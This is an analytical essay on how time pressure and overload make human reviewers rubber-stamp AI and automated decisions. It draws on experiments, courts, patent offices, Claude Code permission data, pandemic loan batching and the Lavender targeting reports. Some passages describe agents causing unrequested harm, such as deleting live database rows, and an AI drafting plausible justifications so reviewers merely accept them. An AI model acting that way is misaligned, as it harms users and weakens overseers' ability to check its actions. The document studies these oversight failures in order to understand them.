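Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used a task that needs no training, which let them recruit far more people. Paid online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. They read a list of symptoms and a set of rules, then chose one medicine. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but weaker one scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0. For participants who received AI advice, the AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Swaroop and colleagues defined over-reliance as the share of weaker or wrong recommendations that a participant followed.

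Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two arrangements and puzzles with no advice, and a smaller group never got advice. Two clocks created the time pressure, one for the whole shift and one that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, and the clocks appeared in every other shift. The table gives the averages without and with the clocks.

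| When the advice appeared | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.58, then 0.59 | 63, then 41 | not applicable |
| With the puzzle | 0.74, then 0.72 | 48, then 39 | 51%, then 56% |
| After a first answer | 0.75, then 0.75 | 65, then 56 | 37%, then 42% |
| Random mix | 0.70, then 0.65 | 61, then 44 | 59%, then 65% |

Over-reliance was five or six points higher with the clocks in every group that had advice, but the rise was not significant for people who saw the advice with the puzzle. The design may have hidden an effect, because people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked a single 20-minute shift, with or without the clocks. This time, the clocks significantly increased over-reliance among people who saw the advice with the puzzle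 (p = 0.008). These people were also faster than those who answered first, and about as accurate.

The lingering haste in the first experiment suggests that a review desk that learns to approve quickly during a surge may keep the habit once the number of proposals returns to normal and there is time for proper checks. A twenty-minute experiment cannot show how long the habit would last.

Swaroop and colleagues also tested whether the same people kept over-relying on the AI. They split participants into a half that over-relied more and a half that over-relied less. A person's group early in the session predicted their group later, with and without time pressure, but personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly. In an exploratory analysis, the half that over-relied less scored better with AI help than either unaided people or the AI alone, while the other half did not. The reported link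 between over-reliance and faster answers is doubtful. The paper gives a correlation of −0.04 with a p-value of 0.0008, but a correlation that small among some 140 people would normally give a p-value above 0.6.

When some reviewers consistently catch more errors than others, an average catch rate can mislead a manager. An office with a catch rate of 50% might have ten reviewers who each catch about half of the errors, or five who catch nearly all and five who catch almost none. In the second case, which reviewers are on duty when the surge begins would matter as much as how many.

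Experience gives some protection. Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI system fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of years in the profession. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for specialists in ultrasound, describes a randomised experiment on reading mammograms in which software sometimes gave a deliberately wrong classification. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the software was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced. These figures cover only cases with wrong advice, so they are not directly comparable with the pathologists' 7%, which is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the advice was sound.

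The same review describes clinicians who followed wrong AI advice when reading chest X-rays, even after being told that the system was unreliable. Warning reviewers at the start of a crisis that the AI system may not handle it well would not necessarily make them check the system's decisions more carefully.

### When hurrying costs little accuracy

Some of these results count against the idea that hurried reviewers make more mistakes. In the first alien experiment, people without AI help worked 35% faster with the clocks and scored just as well. People who saw the AI's advice with the puzzle took 19% less time and scored 0.72, down from 0.74. Each score has a standard error of 0.02, so a loss of several points is possible, but a much larger one is very unlikely.

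One explanation is the shape of the catch-rate curve. Unhurried people may keep going after more checking stops helping much, so losing that time does little harm. But the crisis in the ten-reviewer example cuts review time by 68%, while the clocks in the alien experiment shortened the average answer by 14% to 35%.

Neither experiment forced anyone to stop when time ran out. In the alien puzzle experiment, the clock kept counting past zero, and average times were under the recommended 60 seconds in every group with a clock. Most people who saw the advice with the puzzle took less than a minute even without a clock. The pathologists had less time, only ten seconds, but a quick look is normal practice for their task. The experiments therefore tested the feeling of being hurried more than a real shortage of time. A proposal that takes two minutes to read would be a harder test.

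Accuracy can also hold up because the advice is good. The AI system in the alien puzzles averaged 0.70, while people working without it averaged 0.58. A participant who copied every recommendation would have lost points on the bad ones but still averaged more than people working alone. Over-reliance can therefore rise under pressure with little change in the average score, and a manager who tracks only that score would miss it. Copying helps only as long as the AI system is better than the people checking it, and a crisis may change that.

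Earlier findings are also mixed. Swaroop and colleagues report that studies of decisions without AI consistently find that time pressure makes them worse. They expected the same with AI advice because a recommendation can act as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust by thinking. Hurried people may stop adjusting sooner and end up closer to it. But Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation under time limits and another, by Rieger and Manzey, in which they relied on it less. Swaroop and colleagues mention a study by Cao and colleagues in which the direction of the effect depended on the task and on when the pressure began.

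### Deciding before seeing the advice

An office worried about over-reliance could require reviewers to reach their own view before they see the AI system's suggestion. Psychologists call such measures *cognitive forcing* because they make people think when they might otherwise accept an answer. This requirement reduced over-reliance in the alien experiments. When people were timed in the first experiment, those who answered before seeing the advice followed 42% of the poor recommendations, compared with 56% for those who saw the advice with the puzzle.

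Answers also took longer under the rule, 56 seconds compared with 39 when the advice came with the puzzle, so a desk that adopted it would get through about 30% fewer cases in the same hours. The two groups' scores were similar. People who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to advice, and so miss good advice as well as bad.

A trial with 48 physicians, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, gave a less encouraging result. According to *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely's (2026) commentary on the trial, researchers gave the physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

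Physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI system's answer did no better overall than those who saw the answer first. In the final block they scored 52%, against 65% for the answer-first group. Neely gives no margin of error for this difference, and the two groups were drawn from only 48 people, so it is safer to conclude that forming a view first did not help than that it did harm. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which cognitive forcing also failed to reduce diagnostic errors, in that case among medical students.

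In the final block, the AI system was always wrong, so physicians who scored 58% must have rejected its answer more often than not. The researchers had also mismatched the sounds and pictures in that block, so part of the fall in scores may reflect a harder task rather than misplaced trust. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the system failed far more abruptly than most do in practice. By his account, time and workload did not change during the trial. The trial is relevant to the point in a crisis when unfamiliar conditions cause an AI system to start failing, and it suggests that many reviewers would not notice.

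The pathology experiment suggests how deciding first could backfire. When the AI estimate was close to an expert's own mistaken estimate, the AI estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's earlier estimate had 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Rosbach and colleagues call this *false confirmation*, because a wrong answer becomes more convincing when it matches a mistake the person has already made. A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's estimate makes such a match possible. The figures come from only 78 close cases and 139 distant ones.

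Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen false confirmation, but the pressure seemed to weaken it. Their measure for this comparison tracks how far people stayed from the AI estimate as it moved away from their own. The measure would also fall if hurried experts gave more weight to every AI estimate, whether or not it agreed with theirs. The result is therefore probably another sign of the general rise in reliance on the AI, which is close to the explanation that Rosbach and colleagues prefer.

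Deciding first seems most likely to help when reviewers can work out the answer themselves, as they could in the alien puzzles, which gave them all the rules. A hospital analyst with a log entry and no reply from the ward has much less information, and might do better to spend the time gathering one more fact than to commit to a guess.

### Stakes, shifts and colleagues

Experiments with planted errors cannot put much at risk. Anthropic's testers could not destroy anything, the alien patients were fictional, and the pathologists' estimates did not affect any patient's care. With real stakes, a developer whose own database is in danger may read a command more carefully, while a reviewer who expects blame for a delay may approve more readily. Rosbach and colleagues think their experts may have taken less care than they do at work, partly because the images came without clinical background.

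The experiments were also short. The alien puzzles lasted 20 minutes, and each round of the pathology experiment had 20 images. At the desk with ten reviewers and 320 proposals an hour, each reviewer would face 256 proposals in an eight-hour shift. The longest sessions Anthropic describes have more than 50 earlier prompts. Nobody in these studies worked a second night or came back to a backlog. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure in a laboratory usually comes from a pile of specimens rather than a countdown on each one, and that poor sleep and strained relations at work add to the stress.

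The participants also worked alone. In practice, pathologists commonly ask a colleague for a second opinion, and analysts can do the same when they doubt a proposal. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which asking a group of peers generally reduced biased judgments, but a single colleague who agreed with a wrong diagnosis could make a doctor more confident in it. In a surge, colleagues have their own queues, and one who agrees in a hurry could do more harm than no second opinion.

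## Courts, patent offices and software teams under heavier loads

People in the experiments reviewed decisions for an hour. Appeals judges and patent examiners do similar work for years, and others can lose money or rights because of their decisions. The studies of their work below do not involve AI, but these reviewers also receive a finished proposal from someone else and either let it stand or stop it. A judge reviews a lower court's ruling, and an examiner reviews an inventor's application. Court and patent office records show what reviewers did when they had less time for each case. Records from a coding tool show how often its users approve what an AI agent proposes.

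### Appeals courts after 2002

The US federal courts of appeals must act on every appeal they receive. Between 1990 and 2008 the number of appeals rose by nearly half, while Congress created no new appeals judgeships. Two judges, Richard Posner and John Gibbons, suspected that the workload was making appeals courts more willing to uphold trial judges' rulings. Reversal rates had fallen over the decades, but this was weak evidence because the mix of cases had also changed. If weak appeals make up more of the caseload, judges will reverse a smaller share of rulings even when they review each one just as carefully.

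Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found a way around this problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews deportation orders. From March 2002 the board let a single member uphold almost any order without giving reasons. Its output doubled, and many more people appealed to the federal courts. Most of these appeals went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Caseloads rose by more than 40% in those two courts and changed little in the other circuits.

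Huang studied ordinary civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, employment and copyright, instead of the immigration cases. The civil appeals came from different courts and had nothing to do with deportation, so the surge could affect them mainly by taking up the appeals courts' time. Huang counted how often the judges overturned at least part of a trial court's ruling.

In 1999–2001, appellants succeeded in about 10% of civil appeals in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Three years into the surge, the rate was about 4 percentage points lower in each court (with a standard error of about one point), a drop of roughly a third. The rate stayed fairly flat in the nine other circuits that Huang used for comparison.

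The Second Circuit had earlier run short of judges. By early 1998 five of its thirteen seats were empty, and its chief judge declared an emergency. Reversals fell as the seats emptied, then rebounded sharply after the Senate filled four of them later that year. The formal rules for reviewing a ruling are unlikely to have tightened and loosened so quickly, so workload is the more plausible cause.

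Huang considers several other explanations for the drop in reversals. A change in the mix of civil appeals seems unlikely to explain it, because their number declined as smoothly in the two flooded circuits as elsewhere. The drop also remained when Huang left out people without lawyers and cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers had been drawn into immigration work. Across these checks it ranged from about 3.6 to 6.7 points. Nor do the politics of new judges seem to explain it, since in the earlier shortage departures and new appointments both raised the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, while reversals first fell and then rose. The drop grew over time, whereas the shock of the 2001 attacks should have faded. The neighbouring Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania and gained new judges at a similar rate, showed no such drop.

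Two overloaded courts are still a small sample, and something else they shared could have contributed. *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell 2026), a working paper, reproduces the Second Circuit's dips in reversals from the official court data that Huang used. In a public archive made up largely of published opinions, the court's reversals look flat throughout. Courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse, so such an archive misses many routine approvals. An office that wants to know whether its reviewers have become less careful needs a record of every decision, including routine ones.

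Howell mainly tested whether adding judges raises reversal rates, using data from 24 state appeals courts. Each added judge was associated with a rise of 0.5 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 1.3. Only four of the courts added four or more judges at once, and Howell attributes the inconclusive result to the data. The rebound in the Second Circuit is therefore better evidence that extra reviewers restore scrutiny.

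Court reversals appear to have fallen more steeply than the curve in the ten-reviewer example would predict. If the judges had no spare time and each new case took as long as an old one, 40% more cases would leave 29% less time for each. In the example, that would lower the catch rate from 86% to 76%, a loss of about an eighth, whereas reversals fell by about a third. The comparison is rough, since an immigration appeal may take more or less time than a civil one, and a reversal is not the same as a caught error. But it gives no reason to think the exponential curve exaggerates the harm from lost time.

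Huang's data cannot show whether the missing reversals would have been correct. An appeals judge's main advantage over a trial judge is more time to think, so a judge who loses that time may be right to defer more. Forcing an overloaded court to reverse as often as before could add mistakes. The same reasoning can justify a hurried reviewer who trusts an AI system, provided the system has proved reliable. But a trial judge has at least heard the case, while an AI system in a crisis may face conditions unlike anything in its training.

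### Patent examiners who lose time with each promotion

A patent examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications, and decides whether the invention deserves protection. This takes 19 hours on average, including any argument with the applicant. Obviousness is the hardest ground for refusal to establish. The examiner usually has to find several earlier documents that together cover the invention, then explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

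The patent office gives examiners less time per application as they rise through the pay grades, on the theory that experienced people work faster. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this rule to study the effect of shorter review times. They linked 1.4 million applications decided by July 2012 to about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions across pay grades, so their results do not simply reflect lenient examiners staying longer. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promotion should not bring easier cases.

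The table gives the hours for a simple field and a complex one, and how much the share of applications an examiner grants differs from the same examiner's share at the lowest grade.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Change in grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.8 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +6.4 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +10.2 points |
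| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +13.5 points |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.1 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +19.0 points |

A rise of 19 points is large against an average grant rate of 68%. Frakes and Wasserman's estimate falls to about 11 points when they separate the effect of promotion from that of years in the job, and it ranges from 9 to 19 points across their methods. Examiners seem, if anything, to become stricter with years in the job. Their grant rate jumps when they reach GS-14, then falls by about 7 points over roughly the next nine years, perhaps as they learn to put together a refusal in the shorter time.

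Examiners also seemed to search less. A granted patent lists earlier documents, some from the applicant and some from the examiner. The examiner's share averaged about 55% and fell by 4 percentage points between the lowest grade and the highest. Obviousness averaged 45% of the grounds for refusal, and its share also fell by about 4 points. Both changes are modest for people who had lost half their time. These measures are crude, though, because a list of documents does not show how long anyone searched, and the search figures cover only granted applications.

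Lighter supervision could produce the same pattern, because senior examiners can sign their own decisions and might do less work when nobody checks them. However, 13.5 of the 19 points had accumulated before examiners gained any power to sign alone. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may have informally eased their checks before then, but they argue that a lazy examiner would have cut back on every kind of refusal. Instead, refusals for obviousness, which take the most time, fell the most consistently, and refusals because an invention was useless or of a kind that the law does not protect did not fall at all.

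The evidence on the quality of the extra patents is less convincing. Owners must pay to keep a patent in force, so they tend to drop the ones they do not value. From the lowest grade to the highest, the share of patents renewed fell by 22 percentage points at four years and 42 at eight. Frakes and Wasserman infer that the extra patents were below average in quality.

The extra patents cannot by themselves explain such a large fall in renewals. If examiners at the highest grade grant at least 68% of their applications, and 19 points of that are extra, then the extra patents make up at most 28% of the total. Even if owners had dropped all of them, renewals would have fallen by at most 28%, and the reported fall at eight years is much larger. Hurried examination may have lowered the value of the other patents too, or something else may have changed as examiners rose through the grades. Another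 measure, how often later patents cite a patent, rose at first and then fell back to about its starting level at the highest grade.

The renewal figures are weak evidence of how many of the extra grants were mistakes, because a valid patent may go unrenewed and an invalid one can be worth a great deal to an owner who uses it to demand licence fees. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. On that assumption, the extra grants are mostly errors, and giving every examiner as many hours as the lowest grade gets would mean 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. Their later study of patents on secondary features of drugs, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2023), also concludes that present review times lead examiners to issue some low-quality patents.

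### When only a refusal needs a reason

It takes more work to refuse a patent application or reverse a court ruling than to approve it. The law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who cannot state a reason for refusing it has to grant it. In the appeals courts, the side that lost has to show what went wrong. Huang cites Judge Ruggero Aldisert's warning that courts may affirm some cases because a reversal would need a long, researched opinion. Judge Patricia Wald thought too many appeals failed because someone had not raised the right point in the right way earlier, a ground that lets a court dispose of a case quickly. Under such rules, reviewers who run out of time end up approving, even if they never decide to be lenient.

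Approval prompts for AI systems usually work the same way. Approving takes one click, while refusing leaves the person to explain what was wrong or get the job done some other way. Under the opposite rule, the reviewer would have to give a reason for approving, and a proposal without one would not go ahead. When reviewers were short of time, the result would then be delays and refusals.

In the crisis, if the desk's ten reviewers glance at all 320 proposals an hour, they let through about 3.4 of the 6.4 bad ones. If they must justify each approval, and a proper justification takes the full 6 minutes, they examine 100 proposals and miss about 0.3 bad ones. The other 220 are not approved, and about 216 of those are sound. Requiring a reason thus prevents about three errors an hour but blocks 216 useful actions, so it is worthwhile only if an error does roughly 70 times as much harm as blocking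 a sound proposal. An error could easily be that harmful if it deletes a hospital's records, but probably not if it disconnects a laptop.

A required reason can also become a formality. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) studies drug patents that ended up in court and finds that examiners cut and pasted their refusals and applicants cut and pasted their replies. The paper concludes that more time alone will not fix examination. An AI system could make the problem worse by drafting a plausible reason for each of its proposals, so that the reviewer would only have to accept the reason. It would be better to require a fact that the reviewer got from another source, such as what the ward said on the phone.

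When the Board of Immigration Appeals let one member uphold an order without explanation, more than half of its decisions became unexplained orders, and more of them upheld deportation. The board cleared cases faster, but many people who lost appealed again, which shifted the work it had saved to the appeals courts. Those courts then gave less scrutiny to contract and copyright cases. Reviewers of AI decisions who save time by approving them without giving reasons may likewise shift the checking to another office that hasn't agreed to do it.

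### If AI tools doubled the code changes

Developers on a software team review one another's work in a similar way. A developer submits a change to the code, a colleague reads it, and the team *merges* it into the shared program if it looks sound. If the change later causes trouble, the team can *revert* (undo) it. AI tools can write changes much faster than people can read them.

Suppose AI tools double the number of changes a group of developers submits, while the share their teams merge and the share they later revert both stay the same.

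Such a result would count against the overload argument. In two appeals courts, reversals fell clearly after the workload rose by only about 40%. If software reviewers responded the same way to a doubling of their work, the merge rate should rise as they let more changes through, and so should the revert rate as bad changes reach the shared code.

A flat merge rate would be weak evidence on its own, because a rise in bad code changes can offset a fall in the share of them that reviewers catch. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes were bad before AI tools arrived, and reviewers stopped 8 of them and merged everything else, a merge rate of 92%. If 16 of every 100 are bad afterwards and reviewers stop only half, they still reject 8 and merge 92, but four times as many bad changes get through. A team that already merged almost everything would also have a flat rate, since it had little room to rise.

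A flat revert rate would be stronger evidence that review had held up. If four times as many bad changes were getting through, some of them should have caused trouble and been reverted. The revert rate leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet and faults that developers fix with another change. A team with twice as much new code may also take longer to trace a fault to its source. These gaps could hide a moderate decline in review, but a collapse would be hard to miss for long.

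Even if teams reverted the same share of changes, doubling the number of changes would double the number of reverts. That may be acceptable in exchange for twice the output, but for a hospital or a bank that can tolerate only so many failures a month, the total matters more than the rate.

Flat rates might also mean only that the reviewers still had spare time. A desk that is busy 40% of the time could take on twice the work and still be only 80% busy, whereas a desk that started at 80% would need 60% more reviewer time than it had. Code changes can also usually wait until the next day if a reviewer is busy, and automated tests can reject some bad ones before anyone reads them. The appeals courts had no comparable freedom, because they had to rule on every appeal and their judges pressed one another to clear old cases. Teams that receive large numbers of AI-written security reports from strangers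 are in an even worse position.

The study therefore shows that AI-assisted work can double without lowering the quality of review, at least by the measures teams usually keep. The main difference in a crisis would be that work could not wait until the next day, so reviewers would have to approve, refuse or check it in less time.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Reviewing a finished code change differs from approving each step an AI agent takes while writing it. People who use Claude Code in manual mode do the latter, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, and it thinks many of them click through by reflex. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

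An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that anyone is rubber-stamping. Suppose two people each see 1,000 prompts, of which 30 are dangerous. One reads every prompt and refuses those 30, while the other refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second about 3%. If only five of the prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, and a rate of 97% would mean too many refusals. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

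Courts and patent offices also have high approval rates, but the more informative finding is that those rates changed when reviewers had less time, while the cases stayed much the same. Claude Code's 97% approval rate comes with no such comparison. To see whether time pressure affects it, someone would have to compare similar prompts in its logs from busy and quiet days. Planting errors is a more direct test. Paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is better evidence of careless approval than the 97% rate.

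The 39% shows that users of the same tool do say no. They may not be scrutinising plans more closely than commands, though, because the two questions differ. A plan describes what the agent is about to build, and the user knows best whether that is what they wanted. Rejecting it may only mean asking for a different approach. A command prompt asks whether one step is safe, which is often harder for the user to judge, although most steps are safe. People also see far fewer plans than commands. The contrast suggests that an office may get more from its reviewers by asking them about a whole course of action than about each step, although a sound plan can still contain a harmful step.

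Many users have turned off permission requests rather than just approving them quickly. Claude Code lets people write *allow rules*, which approve certain commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks entirely.

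A narrow allow rule is a sensible way to save attention. Someone who lets the agent list files without asking has fewer prompts to read and loses almost nothing. A rule that covers every Python program removes the prompts for dangerous actions along with the routine ones. The approval rate doesn't count these missing prompts, because they are neither approved nor refused.

This makes the 97% even harder to interpret. People who have exempted routine commands should see riskier prompts on average, so they should approve a smaller share if they are reading carefully. But the most impatient users may have switched the prompts off, leaving a more careful group to answer them. Without knowing which effect is larger, nobody can say whether the remaining prompts get better or worse attention than the full set would have.

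Anthropic also compared outcomes in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged and whose users had agreed to let it use their data, then had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These harm rates are more relevant than approval rates, but the sessions are not a random sample, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

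Removing the prompts may add to the work of colleagues who review finished code. Anthropic says that among business customers, people who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes than those who do not. Some of that gap may exist because busier developers were quicker to adopt the check. If the check causes even part of the increase, the extra code that colleagues must review offsets some of the reviewing it saves developers.

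## Pandemic loans and wartime targets: case reports from crises

Courts and patent offices have decades of records, so researchers can compare busy years with quiet ones. The evidence from emergencies is patchier, but emergencies combine conditions that the experiments kept separate: a jump in the number of cases, less time for each, and real harm when a decision is wrong. The US Small Business Administration faced all three when it lent to struggling firms in 2020. So did the US military when it attacked Iran in 2026 and, according to some Israeli officers, Israel's army in Gaza. In each case, software prepared decisions that a person had to approve. The loan programme is documented in contracts, manuals and audits, but most of what outsiders know about the two wars comes from anonymous sources.

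### Disaster loans approved in batches

The Small Business Administration (SBA) lends to firms hit by hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters. Before the pandemic it received about 65,000 applications a year for its Economic Injury Disaster Loans (EIDL). By late March 2020 it had declared every state a disaster area, and 4.5 million applications arrived between 31 March and 10 April, according to *Idle on EIDL Fraud* (2022), a report by Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. That was about 2,300 times the usual daily rate. By July 2021 the total was nearly 18 million.

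The agency had foreseen a smaller surge. In 2018 it asked bidders for software that could deliver a million recommendations in 60 days, or 12 a minute. In its first eleven days, the pandemic programme received about 280 applications a minute.

Rapid Financial Services, a company that automates business lending, built the system that processed the SBA's disaster-loan applications. The software checked each application against outside databases of identities, bank accounts, email addresses and phone numbers. In less than a second, it recommended that the agency approve the loan, decline it or review it by hand. The agency kept the final decision. It is unclear whether the software counts as AI. The US Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) connects machine learning with the SBA's other large pandemic scheme, the Paycheck Protection Program, and the disaster-loan checks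 look more like fixed rules. Either way, the people who had to approve the results were in much the same position.

Before the pandemic, two SBA employees had to review and approve each loan. Under the new system, an application with a fraud alert generally went to a loan officer and then to a team leader, who could release the money. An application without alerts went straight to the team leader. The SBA then asked Rapid for a function that would let an employee approve as many as 500 applications at once, but the batches ended up holding 25 to 50. The documents describe this approval as the "only inherently governmental check" before the money went out.

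Team leaders approved applications in batches without checking them. The director of the SBA's processing centre told the Select Subcommittee that they could not open the individual files in a batch. From Rapid's data, the subcommittee's staff concluded that as many as 1.6 million of the 3.9 million approved applications may have had no review by any SBA employee. This is rubber-stamping in the strict sense, though not a lapse by the team leaders, since they had nothing on screen to examine.

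Loan officers who reviewed applications by hand had a "production goal" of four an hour, or 15 minutes each. The SBA increased its staff more than fivefold, to over 8,000 people. If all of them had worked at that pace for eight hours a day, they would have needed about 18 working days to review the first eleven days' applications. The original staff of perhaps 1,600 would have needed nearly 90. Putting two people on each file, as the old rule required, could have doubled those times. Proper review was therefore possible, but it would have taken months, and many firms had lost their customers overnight.

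### What the skipped reviews cost

The SBA told Rapid to put applications in batches even if they had one or two signs of possible fraud, such as an email address that failed validation or a business whose registration nobody could confirm. Loan officers saw the files with more serious alerts, but their instructions were to approve applicants who had failed the online identity check and some whom a database listed as dead. An officer following those instructions could spot a stolen identity and still have to approve the loan. By the time the SBA told officers to ask for identification, it had approved more than 1.3 million applications worth over $90 billion.

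The SBA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the 15-minute goal led to "cursory reviews". A contract reviewer told the subcommittee that colleagues felt pressure to meet the goals, which the reviewer called quotas, at the expense of finding fraud. The agency approved nearly all the batched applications but fewer than half of those that the software sent for manual review. Reviewers would not necessarily have refused half of the batched ones, because the software had already separated out the most suspicious applications. But some of the batched applications also carried alerts, and a loan officer might have refused some of those.

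Estimates of the total fraud differ widely. The inspector general found that $86 billion in disaster loans and grants went to applicants with signs of possible fraud. In 2023 the same office estimated that more than $200 billion was potentially fraudulent, about 17% of the money paid out under this programme and the Paycheck Protection Program together. The SBA disputed this and put likely fraud at around $36 billion, or about 3%. GAO cautions that a fraud indicator is not proof of fraud. Neither estimate separates the batched loans from the rest, so neither shows the cost of skipping review.

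The subcommittee's staff also counted only 117 prosecutions, covering at least $45 million, a tiny fraction of any estimate of the fraud. Nearly 95% of the confirmed fraud cases involved applications from late March to August 2020, when controls were weakest, but investigators had also had longer to find those early cases.

SBA staff told the subcommittee that the alerts they allowed into batches were minor and did not present an issue. After August 2020, in response to an inspector general finding, the agency stopped approving applications in batches and had staff review each one by hand. The change came late. According to GAO, the SBA had paid out over $210 billion of an eventual $385 billion before its full anti-fraud process was in place.

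The case for speed was serious, because stay-at-home orders had closed businesses and a loan that arrives after a shop has gone bankrupt does not help its owner. GAO found at least one fraud indicator for 3.7 million of the 13.4 million recipients of the two programmes, so holding all flagged payments would have delayed the money for more than a quarter of them. If the inspector general's 17% is right, delaying all the money would have held up about five legitimate dollars for every suspect one, or about thirty on the SBA's own figure. Even the subcommittee's staff accept that automated checks could be defensible given the unprecedented demand, but they object to approving flagged applications that nobody had read.

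An agency that pays first can try to recover the money later, but recovery also takes reviewers. The SBA eventually sent its inspector general almost 3 million referrals about disaster loans. The inspector general's officials told GAO that about 2 million were unusable because they were duplicates, contained errors or lacked the details an investigator needs. The US immigration board had similarly shifted its work to the appeals courts when it stopped giving reasons for its decisions.

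The 2022 report has a political slant, since Democratic staff wrote it about a Republican administration, but its central facts are well supported. They rest on the contractor's documents and a statement from the SBA official in charge of processing, and GAO and the inspector general had already criticised the batches.

### Twenty seconds for a name in Gaza

The evidence about Israel's army is thinner. Yuval Abraham (2024) described an AI system called Lavender in *‘Lavender’*, an article for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The figures below for the number of names, the time per name and the error rate all come from them.

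In earlier wars, officers said, the army kept a list of a few dozen senior commanders whom it could bomb at home. The list was short enough for an officer to build a case against each person by cross-checking evidence. The Lavender system used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to score each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people, mostly junior members. One officer said the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold.

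An intelligence officer still had to approve each name. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army let officers adopt Lavender's choices without checking why the system had made them or looking at the underlying data. One officer, who described himself as no more than a stamp of approval, said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He used the time mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters.

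The officers said the army knew from a manual check of several hundred names that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. The system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. The error rate may have been higher whenever the army lowered the score threshold, since borderline scores should contain more mistakes.

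Twenty more seconds would have made little difference, because the officer checked only whether the target was a man. That check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake. It could therefore catch only a small share of the system's mistakes, and catching more would have required a different kind of check.

Better review would not have prevented many of the civilian deaths either, because they would have occurred even if the targets had been correctly identified. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and that it often attacked people in their family homes.

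The army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that army rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham points to a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military intelligence unit's AI centre described using machine learning to find Hamas members during the fighting in 2021. The lecture makes the denial about AI harder to accept, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a name in 2023.

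The army's account of its rules and the officers' account of their work can also both be partly true, since a rule can require an independent examination that an officer then completes in 20 seconds. The army's logs could show how long the examinations took, because they should record when each officer opened and approved each name.

The length of the list does not seem to explain the short checks by itself. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At 15 minutes each, the SBA's target for a loan, 50 officers would have needed about 23 shifts, which is within an army's means. But if building a proper case took a full working day, the same 50 officers would have needed two years, and the army could not have used most of the list during the fighting. How far overload explains the checks therefore depends on how much evidence the army required before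 an attack, which by the officers' account was very little.

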